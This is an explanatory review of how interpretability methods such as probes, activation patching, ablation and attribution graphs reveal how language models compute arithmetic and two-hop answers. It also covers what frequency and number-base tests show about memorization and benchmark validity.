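# How language models compute arithmetic and multi-hop answers, and what this shows about their benchmark scores

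## How a language model produces an answer and how researchers look inside it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and usually report the share a model gets right. Researchers in a separate field, mechanistic interpretability, study how a model arrives at its answers by examining and altering the numbers it computes as it produces them. Arithmetic and questions that chain several facts suit this kind of study because researchers can write down the steps that should lead to the answer and then look for them in the model.

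A language model could answer 36+59 correctly because it memorized the sum from its training text. It could also combine two rough rules: the total is somewhere in the nineties, and a 6 plus a 9 ends in 5. Or it could use the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. The prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" poses a two-hop question, one whose answer requires chaining two facts, and a model could also answer it in several ways. It might recall a nearly identical sentence, favor Austin because Dallas and Austin often appear together, or work out the unstated middle item (Texas, the "bridge entity") and then retrieve its capital. A correct answer earns the same benchmark point whichever method produced it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced both examples inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku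 and found that the model combined methods. It used a rough estimate alongside an exact last digit for the sum, and a real Texas step alongside a shortcut for the capital.

Common scoring methods do not detect the difference. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% score at least partly by exact match, which checks whether the answer equals the expected one. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is scored this way, although it is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning.

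Test designers in psychology call the skill a test is meant to measure the *construct*, and the way a test taker reaches an answer the *response process*. A high score is good evidence of the construct only if the response process is of the right kind. In *Validity evidence based on response processes*, Padilla and Benítez (2014) trace the explicit demand for evidence about response processes to the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which also contains a warning that people can solve some items in unintended ways. Researchers study people's response processes through interviews, response times and eye movements. If they have a language model's files, they can record every intermediate number the model computes and overwrite any of them.

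### From text to answer

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) gives the example 347+231=578. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 keep 578 as one token, while Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split it into 5, 7 and 8. Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, and the place value of 123 depends on how many digits follow it.

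How a number is split into tokens matters because a model produces one token per *forward pass*, which is one run of the network from the input text to a prediction of the next token. Llama 3 must compute all three digits of 578 in a single pass. Qwen 2 must compute only the 5 in its first pass and can compute the 7 and the 8 in two further passes, which take the digits already written as input. Two models that score differently on the same sums may therefore have done different tasks. Readers can seldom check this, because only about 10% of the 120 recent papers on numeric reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed report how their models split numbers.

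Inside the pass, each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, at its own position in the sequence. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. For one position,

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the attention part of that layer adds and m(l) is what the MLP part adds (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). This running total is the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An *attention head* copies information from one token position to another. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of *neurons*, and a neuron is a single number that depends on the current state and determines how strongly the MLP adds one fixed vector to the stream. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for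 every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226-68=" as its running example for Llama 3 8B, which reads it as four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The model predicts the result at the equals sign, whose vector starts out with no information about 226 or 68. Attention has to bring that information over, and the model has to compute 158 from it by the final layer.

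That constraint applies to a *direct answer*, one given with no written reasoning before it. If a model first writes "Dallas is in Texas", later passes have the word "Texas" in their input and only need to find the second fact. Most experiments on arithmetic circuits use direct answers, which keep the computation inside one pass or a few, so their results may not apply to a model that writes out its working.

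### Reading a state

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a value from a model's internal state. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position of Llama 3 8B to pick the correct result from 1,000 possibilities. The probes were highly accurate only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onward. Baeumel and colleagues used probes to study how tokenization affects the internal states of small models that they trained on three-digit sums, with the units digit of the result written first. In models that wrote one digit at a time, probes at the equals sign could read the units digit but performed at about chance on the other two. In models that wrote the result as one token, probes could read all three digits by the last layer. Both studies show where a model carries information, but the model may never use that information.

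The *logit lens* applies the model's final conversion to an intermediate vector, which gives the tokens that the vector favors at that point. It needs no training, and researchers can apply it to the residual stream or to the fixed vector that a single neuron adds. It misses information in a form that only later layers can use. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to one operand and often provide input for later layers without directly promoting any result. Finding no trace of 158 with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet made progress toward it.

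### Changing a state

*PatchLens* (2026) contrasts probes and the logit lens, which only read a model's internal states, with activation patching, which changes them. To patch an activation, researchers replace an internal state with the one the model computed for another prompt and observe how the output changes.

Nikankin and colleagues first run the model on "21+17=", whose answer is 38, and store the output of every component. They then run it on "226-68=", whose answer is 158, but replace the output of one component at one position, such as the layer 20 MLP at the equals sign, with its stored output from the first problem. The remaining layers run as usual. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that MLP carried information that distinguishes the two problems. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere, or another component also supplied it. Repeating this for each component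 and position shows which ones affect the answer.

The measure of effect averages two relative changes. With P for probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it,

E = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and that of 158 falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The two terms are 2 and 1, so E is 1.5, but the model would still answer 158 because it remains the more likely of the two. Relative changes can also be very large when the starting probability is very small. A high E therefore shows that a place in the model influences the answer, but not necessarily that it determines the answer.

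The prompts determine what a patch can reveal. "21+17=" and "226-68=" differ in both operands, the operator and the result, so any of these differences could cause a large effect. A narrower patch can be more informative. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified the neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity tracks the units digits. While the model computed 347+231=578, they replaced the activity of those neurons with their activity from 261+512=773. The model's answer became 573, with only the last digit taken from the other sum. The patch had exactly this effect in 51% of their test pairs for addition.

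The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two experiments. Inserting a state from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the behavior. The reverse insertion tests whether it is *necessary*. If two attention heads both carry the operand 68 to the final position, corrupting either one alone leaves the answer intact, so a sweep that corrupts one component at a time misses both. In either direction, the result holds only for the kind of prompt used in the experiment.

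A newer objection is that explanations of a whole mechanism add up such measurements, which tends to assume that patching a head would shift the answer by the same amount after an earlier head had changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot test this assumption, because it never reaches the states in which both heads have changed. They then tested it on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that works out which of two names completes a sentence. The later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so the assumption held in that circuit. Arithmetic circuits would need their own test.

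### The first causal map of arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) applied patching to arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, which is the source of the measure E. They called the method causal mediation analysis, which treats the prompt as the cause, the answer as the effect, and each attention or MLP block as a possible mediator between them. They mainly studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with questions of the form "How much is 25 plus 7?" and numbers up to 300.

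Patching had a large effect in the first MLP at the operand tokens, in attention blocks 11 to 18 at the last token, and in the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. This suggested that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt and that later MLPs write the result there. But an MLP that only passed the operands along would also show an effect, so the researchers added a control using pairs of questions with different operands and the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Patching a component in such a pair should still have an effect if the component carries the operands, but not if it carries the result.

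The late MLPs seemed to carry the result. Stolfo and colleagues computed what share of the MLPs' total effect (on a logarithmic scale) came from those in the second half of the network at the last token. In GPT-J, that share was 40.2% when the two results differed and 4.4% when they were the same. It dropped similarly in the other models, from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B, from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA 7B, and from 33.5% to 7.4% in Goat, a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic.

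The attention blocks with the largest effect stayed much the same in both conditions, as expected if they move operands. The late MLPs also mattered far less when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt (8.7%) or recall a fact (4.2%), so their role is not simply to produce numbers or answers.

This is strong evidence about where the result appears but hardly any evidence about how the model computes it. The same late MLPs could hold a table of memorized sums, a set of rough rules or a proper procedure for addition. The main experiments treated each block as a whole, and the arithmetic questions were all short and synthetic. The researchers did patch the neurons of one late MLP in GPT-J one by one, but only to test whether different tasks rely on the same neurons. Later work examined what individual neurons compute, yet *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still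 describes a unified account of arithmetic in these models as an open problem.

### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting its output to zero or by setting it to its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. They also warn that ablation tends to push a model further from its normal states than patching does, so some of the damage may come from the abnormal state rather than from the missing component. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because in some models a backup component becomes active when researchers remove the main one. In one case the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the main component looked less than a third as important as it was.

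With patching and ablation together, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components that accounts for most of its behavior on a task. To check a candidate, they keep the circuit, ablate everything else and see how much of the behavior survives. Nikankin and colleagues express the result as *circuit faithfulness*:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(empty)) / (NL(M) − NL(empty)).

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 when the correct answer has the highest logit. M is the whole model, c is the model with every component outside the circuit set to its average, and "empty" is the model with every component set to its average. In a made-up example where NL(M) is 1, NL(c) is 0.94 and NL(empty) is 0.40, the faithfulness is (0.94 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.90.

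For Llama 3 8B, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations, which Nikankin and colleagues read as 96% of the model's performance. But faithfulness measures how close the correct answer comes to ranking first, not how often it ranks first. In the invented case, faithfulness is 0.90, yet the circuit alone would answer wrongly, because NL(c) is below 1 and so another token outranks the correct one. The test also used only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so the circuit explains the model's correct answers and may differ from whatever produces its errors.

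### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, built from *sparse features*. These are artificial neurons. Only a few are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5". The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

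The researchers use these features to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced each other and the answer on one prompt. They run the prompt, add a correction wherever the substitute model differs from the original, calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one, and delete the weak connections. With default settings, this pruning keeps about a tenth of the features and other nodes, and loses about 20% of the behavior the graph explains.

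An attribution graph can show a chain of intermediate steps that nobody thought to probe for. It is the most informative of these tools but also the least direct, because it relies on a substitute for the original model. Without corrections, the best substitute for a small 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts chosen to leave out the easy cases. Corrections force the outputs to match exactly, but the two models could still work differently inside. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it can follow information from one token to another but can't explain why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain this.

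Lindsey and colleagues report gaining satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they draw the cases they present from that quarter. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as they would expect from the graph. Researchers outside Anthropic can now do the same on open models. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented the method, and a public library supports small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

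## A value that can be read inside a model versus a value the model uses

To answer "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", a person would work out that B is 5 and then add 1. A language model might do the same, and researchers who look for the 5 inside it need to distinguish four states of that value at a given token position and layer. The value is *absent* if the model's state there doesn't vary with it. It is *copied* if the state varies with it only because attention has brought over digits from the prompt, here the 2 and the 3. It is *computed* if the model has combined those digits into a 5. It is *used* if later layers draw on it there, so changing it would change the answer. Later layers may use a value that was only copied, or not use one that was computed.

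Some studies infer what a model has computed directly from a probe's accuracy. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave Qwen2.5-7B problems like the one above and trained a probe for every position and layer. They treated a value as computed once the accuracy passed 90%. For B, accuracy peaked at 50.5% while the model read the problem and reached 100% while it wrote out its steps, so they concluded that the model works out such values only as it writes. They also supported this conclusion by patching the model's states.

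Reading the probes this way assumes that a successful probe shows the model computed the value and that a failed one shows it didn't. Merin (2026) tested both assumptions in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* and found that neither is reliable.

### A digit that is present but hard to read

Merin built 137 families of ten prompts from 77 word problems. The prompts in a family were identical except for the last digit of one number, so any difference between their internal states must come from that digit. The probes read the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

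A standard probe takes one prompt at a time and is tested on questions unlike those it was trained on. It read the digit with an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27, where chance is 0.10. Merin then subtracted each family's average state from its ten members and trained the same kind of probe on what remained. This *minimal-pair probe* averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and scored 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth. Even with about 45,000 training questions, single-prompt probes reached at most 0.52, and only at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

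The digit was present in the state, but changing it made little difference, while changing the question made a large difference along the same directions. In one model, the differences among the ten versions of a question were only 5 to 7% as large as the differences between questions. When only the numbers varied, in bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe read both operands almost perfectly. A failed probe on varied questions is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent.

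The minimal-pair probe needs all ten versions of a question, so it can show that a digit is present but cannot identify which digit a new prompt contains. Merin showed the gap only for copied digits, and computed values in language models may be easier or harder to read.

Successful probes are ambiguous for a different reason. Merin added a sentence about a park with 43 red benches to the word problems. At the last token, the minimal-pair probe read the irrelevant number at 0.96 to 1.00 and the color at 0.99 to 1.00. If such details reach the end of the prompt, the operands of a sum probably do too, and a probe may be able to work out the sum from them. A linear probe gives every possible answer s a score and picks the highest. From separate codes for two digits a and b, it can learn the score

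s × (a + b) − s²/2,

which is highest when s equals a + b. The probe would then read the sum perfectly in a model that had never added the digits.

### Testing for more than copies

In this protocol, Merin varies both operands, keeps the rest of the problem fixed, and tests a candidate value in several ways. The first test measures how accurate a probe could be if it read only copies of the input digits. Merin trains the same probe on idealized codes of those digits and calls its accuracy the *copy ceiling*. The candidate is usually the remainder when the sum is divided by 5, which no linear probe can read perfectly from separate codes of the two digits. Accuracy above the ceiling rules out the explanation that the probe is only reading copies.

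This result shows that the model has combined the operands, but not that it has added them, because a general mixture of a and b could make a − b as readable as a + b. The next test therefore uses pairs of problems that differ only in their operation. If the model has computed the needed value, the sum should be more readable than the difference in the addition problems, and less readable in the subtraction problems.

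Merin's first version of this test compared probe accuracies, and it failed on a case with a known answer. Qwen2.5-7B was solving two-step problems and writing the intermediate value b before the answer. It must have had b available one token before writing it, but the test scored 0.017 there, below the required 0.05. The state at that point encoded the particular pair of operands, so a probe could read any function of the pair. Probes read even four random functions with 0.99 to 1.00 accuracy, so accuracy on the correct operation could not be much higher.

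The replacement measures how much of the state each value accounts for. After removing the copies statistically, Merin calculates the share V of the remaining variance that each value explains. With V₊ for plus problems and V₋ for minus problems,

D₊ = V₊(a+b) − V₊(a−b)
D₋ = V₋(a−b) − V₋(a+b)
I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2.

A model that always favors sums would have a higher D₊ and an equally lower D₋, so the preference cancels out in I. Merin divides I by N, the average share explained by the value that the problem needs. As an invented example, suppose the sum explains 12% and the difference 4% in plus problems, while the sum explains 3% and the difference 11% in minus problems. Then I is 8 points, N is 11.5 points and the ratio is 0.70.

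A mixture could also favor the right operation by accident, so Merin needed a minimum ratio for passing the test. He simulated 420 sets of states that contained copies and a generic mixture of the inputs but no computed value. The largest ratio among them was 0.19, and he set the minimum at 0.30. He then applied the new test to two cases he had not used to develop it, and both passed, with ratios of 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Mistral-7B. None of 420 new simulations passed, but one of 270 in a later set did.

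Merin also ranks the candidate against every other combination of the inputs, but uses the ranking only as a description. This is because models represent numbers partly through repeating patterns, which make some combinations easier to read than others, whether or not the model uses those combinations.

### Testing for use

The last test uses activation patching, but swaps only the part of the state that carries the candidate value. Swapping a random part of the same size shows how often the answer would change anyway, and swapping the whole state shows whether anything at that position affects the answer. The directions that carry the copied input are removed first, because otherwise the swap could change the answer through the copy. In one arithmetic task, the swap changed the value the model wrote in 30% of pairs when the copy was left in place and in 2% when it was removed.

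The swap worked on values that the model was about to write (61% of pairs) and on values that it had just written and would use four tokens later (81%). Both are easy cases. Merin used two-hop questions to test a harder one, a value that the model uses but never writes.

Qwen2.5-7B completed the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" for 1,038 cities in 25 countries, without ever writing the country's name. Part of the model's internal state at the last token of the city's name encodes the country. Replacing that part with the same part from a city in another country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Replacing the whole state did so in 85%, so the country part accounted for nearly all of the effect. Random swaps and swaps of the directions that encode the city's name never changed the answer in this way.

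A simple classifier could also read the country at the last token of the prompt, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onward. But replacing the whole state there had no effect through layer 20. The country was thus readable at two positions in the same prompt, and finding out which one affected the answer required an intervention.

The operation test cannot distinguish a value the model uses from one that can only be read inside it. In small transformers that Merin trained from scratch, the test was positive wherever the value was present, including positions where nothing used it. In all five models, the swap detected the value only where the model used it. However, these controls involve strong signals. Several results were unclear when Merin applied the protocol to two-step arithmetic and to Ouro, a model that runs its layers several times.

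### The same gap in other models

Researchers were concerned about reading too much into probes before this work. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that models can encode linguistic properties that the task they are trained on does not require.

A model can also use a value that probes read poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model trained to count objects. In its final layers, probes could read the count from the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions did not change the output. In its middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the objects' positions, yet patching one object's state from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the output from 1 to 2. Choosing where to intervene by probe accuracy would have missed the middle-layer positions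 that affected the output.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that a true/false probe relies on in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with those that most affect the model's own output. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features reversed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

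A model can encode the correct answer and still output a wrong one. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer read the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy on trials the model got wrong, 37 times chance. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pattern in letter counting.

### When removing a component has little effect

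Interventions are a more direct test than probes of whether a model uses a value, but backups can hide a component's role. In the GPT-2 small circuit that chooses between two names, three heads mainly write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changed the model's margin in favor of that name by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight other heads made up for the loss. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring how much more each head matters once the main heads are gone.

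Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They weakened the signal from key neurons in steps and found that the contributions of most of the later components they examined changed linearly, with no threshold. In their account, many of these components already oppose the main one in the intact model, and removing the main component also removes that opposition. If the main component adds 5 points to the answer's margin and an opposing component subtracts 2, removing the main component lowers the margin by only 3 points.

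Merin's null result at the last token shows that the model does not depend on the country there under normal conditions, but the country there could still serve as a backup. Replacing the state at the last token leaves the city's token intact, so later layers can still get the country from the city's token. To test for a backup, researchers would need to block that route and repeat the swap.

### When an intervention creates its own effect

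An intervention can also make a model produce the expected answer through a process it doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that swapping part of a state can work through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that several common methods produce states outside a model's natural range. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute.

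A toy network built by the researchers shows how an intervention on a model's internal state can mislead. The network assigns a four-number state to class A if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit is active only when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ is positive, which never happens for the network's natural states. The researchers added the average difference between the two classes to a class B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), which gave (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). For this new state, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ is 0.5. The network switched to class A as expected, but only because the change activated the third unit, which no natural class A state does.

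Measuring how far a state lies from natural ones does not reliably catch this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which successful interventions depended on those pathways. Two standard distance measures identified these interventions worse than chance on one task and at best slightly better than chance on the other. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on detectably abnormal activity in later layers. The share was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, in which the researchers kept the method from using the directions that normally carry the information.

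Methods that learn which part of a state to swap are especially prone to this, because they are trained to change the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared such swaps with replacing the whole state at the same place. At one word in a movie review, replacing the whole state had 10% of the effect of changing the entire input, while swapping only a learned direction within that state had 86%. Across six models, they found 4,630 places where replacing the whole state had no detectable effect, but swapping the learned direction had a detectable effect at 4,300 of them. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect alongside the effect of any learned swap.

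Merin's country swap does well by this standard. He built it from the average states for each country instead of training it to change the answer, and it changed the answer slightly less often than the whole-state swap did. The country swap still creates odd combinations, such as the city of Lyon with the country component of Japan. But the whole-state swap inserts a state that the model produced for another city, and it had a similar effect, so a hidden pathway is an unlikely explanation for the country swap's result.

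## Memorized answers: tests with rare numbers and unfamiliar number bases

Researchers who can see only a model's answers can still test for memorization by asking questions where memory and calculation should give different results. But "memorization" has three meanings in this research, and each leads to different predictions.

A model might do arithmetic by recalling *stored answers*. It would then hold "24 times 18 is 432" as a single fact, like the capital of France, and its accuracy on that product would depend on how often it appeared in the training data. If the rules of the problem changed, the model would give the old answer or guess.

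A model might instead have a *condition-bound procedure*, meaning that it can calculate, but only under conditions implicit in most training text, such as base 10. Such a model should handle rare numbers well, because the procedure works on any digits, but it should make more mistakes in other bases.

In its loosest sense, memorization is a *density effect*, meaning that accuracy rises with the amount of similar training text. Accuracy should then decline gradually as numbers and bases become rarer. Both stored answers and a real calculation applied to poorly learned inputs would produce this pattern, so the scores alone don't show which mechanism the model uses.

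### Rare and frequent operands

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-J and two smaller models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, are more accurate on numbers that appear more often in their training data. All three were trained on the Pile, a public 800 GB text collection, so the researchers could count how often each integer of up to six digits appears in it and how often two numbers occur within five words of each other.

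They then asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", usually after 2 to 16 solved examples. The first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50, which gave 5,000 questions each for addition and multiplication. Nine further tasks hid the operation behind a "#" sign or converted units of time. For each task they calculated a performance gap,

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

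With two solved examples, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication questions correctly, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on questions with frequent first operands than on those with rare ones. Ranking questions by how often the first operand and the correct answer appear close together increased the gap to 89.9 points. GPT-J answered 88.2% of the addition questions correctly, and the corresponding gaps were 16.8 and 21.9 points. The smaller models were less accurate overall and also did best on frequent numbers.

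The gap is larger for operands that appear near their answers, as we would expect if models stored answers. But frequent numbers can also be easier to calculate with. According to a review, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text. The most frequent tenth of a hundred operands is only ten numbers, probably mostly small or round ones. Since 3×20 takes less work than 87×43, a person working by hand would show a gap too.

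Comparing numbers of similar size reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate on multiples of 24 than on multiples of 23, and 24 is the more frequent number. However, multiples of 24 are always even, so they have only five possible last digits, while multiples of 23 can end in any of the ten. A model with a rough rule for last digits would therefore also do better on 24.

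How often a number appears in training data could also affect the inputs to a calculation. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that in most of the models studied, number embeddings, the vectors that represent number tokens as inputs, follow a wave-like pattern. Departures from this pattern account for some arithmetic errors, and moving the vectors onto it improved accuracy. This gave the models no new sums, so at least some of the errors came from imprecise inputs rather than missing answers. If rarer numbers have less precise vectors, which is plausible, a model that calculates every answer would still be less accurate on those numbers.

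Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and allow for such confounders. They also note that even their "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. The gap disappeared in one task, converting decades to years, where GPT-J only had to append a zero and reached 99.6% with eight examples in the prompt. To separate frequency from difficulty in the other tasks, an experiment would have to change how often particular numbers appear in training while keeping the questions the same.

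### The same sum in another base

Changing the number base tests more directly whether a model's procedure works only under familiar conditions, because the digits stay familiar while the rule for carrying changes. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. In 27 + 35, the right column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so it leaves 3 and carries 1. The left column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. A base-10 procedure carries at ten, so it leaves 2 in the right column and gives 62. As a check, 27 and 35 in base 9 equal 25 and 32 in base 10, and their sum is 57, which is six nines and three.

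Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models of the time 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. Outside base 10 they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the base would score zero. To check whether a model had understood the base, they also asked it for the number after a given number. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18. These are the results for GPT-4, in percent correct:

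| Test | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit sums, no request for steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Two-digit sums, written steps | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Two-digit sums, written steps, 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Four-digit sums, written steps | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

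When not asked to work in steps, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 all scored at least 98.7% in base 10 and at most 6.6% in base 9. The low scores of Claude and PaLM-2 are hard to interpret because of their results on the next-number check. Half of the check's questions start from a number ending in 0, and half from a number ending in the base's highest digit, which is 8 in base 9. A model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would get only the first half right, scoring 50% in base 9. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so they may never have switched bases.

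GPT-4 passed the check in base 9 nine times out of ten but still got most of the sums wrong, which is much better evidence that its skill at addition depended on base 10. It also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to bases 8 and 16 being more common.

Stored answers could explain the two-digit results, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. They are a poor explanation for longer sums, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and GPT-4 answered 83.4% of four-digit sums correctly in base 10. Accuracy falls more slowly with length in base 10 than in the other bases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memorization, but a well-practiced base-10 procedure would produce the same pattern. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that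 studies of individual neurons also point to collections of small rules.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt and no further training, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap with base 10 remained and that the gains were leveling off. Even so, the score from the first prompt understated what the model could do by more than half.

The bases may also differ in difficulty. Because of how the researchers selected sums, every item in bases 8 and 9 involves a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 do not. Carrying can't explain GPT-4's errors, since the model got all 1,000 base-10 sums right, including those with carries. Unfamiliar notation is a more serious concern, especially in bases 11 and 16, which use letters as digits. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues found in *1,729 vs. 1729* that accuracy drops substantially when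 numbers are written in less common scripts or formats, even though the mathematics is identical. Some of the accuracy loss in unfamiliar bases may therefore come from reading the numbers rather than adding them.

### Newer models, with and without written reasoning

Later tests of changed notation gave conflicting results. Yan, Lu and Xu (2025) report in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* that models scored at most 7.5% on sums with symbolic inputs. They also found that stating the rules in the prompt lowered performance by 29.49%, and they conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying rules. But GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all the non-decimal puzzles in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), even when the symbols were random tokens.

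Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the closest recent measurement to Wu's in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*. They tested eight open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10. The numbers had one to ten digits, the base-7 prompts stated the carry rule, and each model attempted each problem 32 times. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts.

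Giving a model several attempts at each problem can show whether it lacks a skill or applies it unreliably. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, was right on 8% of its first attempts at three-digit addition in base 7, but it solved 98% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Guessing would rarely find a three-digit sum in 32 tries, so the model could add in base 7 but seldom did so correctly. It solved no base-7 multiplication problems with seven or more digits. The token limit may have contributed to such failures, since attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens and some probably reached the limit of 10,240 before finishing.

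A model's score can also depend on how its response begins. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) asked similar models questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" (the answer is 12). By default, the models mostly worked straight through without checking. When the researchers made them start with a word such as "Okay", which tends to trigger longer working with checks, performance improved by up to 60%, so the low scores were partly due to the models' default way of working through the questions.

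Written reasoning makes a large difference in base 10 too. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, compared with 76.6% and 98.4% for addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that several leading models, when asked for just the answer to a base-10 sum, become less accurate as the numbers get longer, and that most make errors at 20 digits. A fair test of another base therefore needs a base-10 score from the same model, with the same amount of written reasoning.

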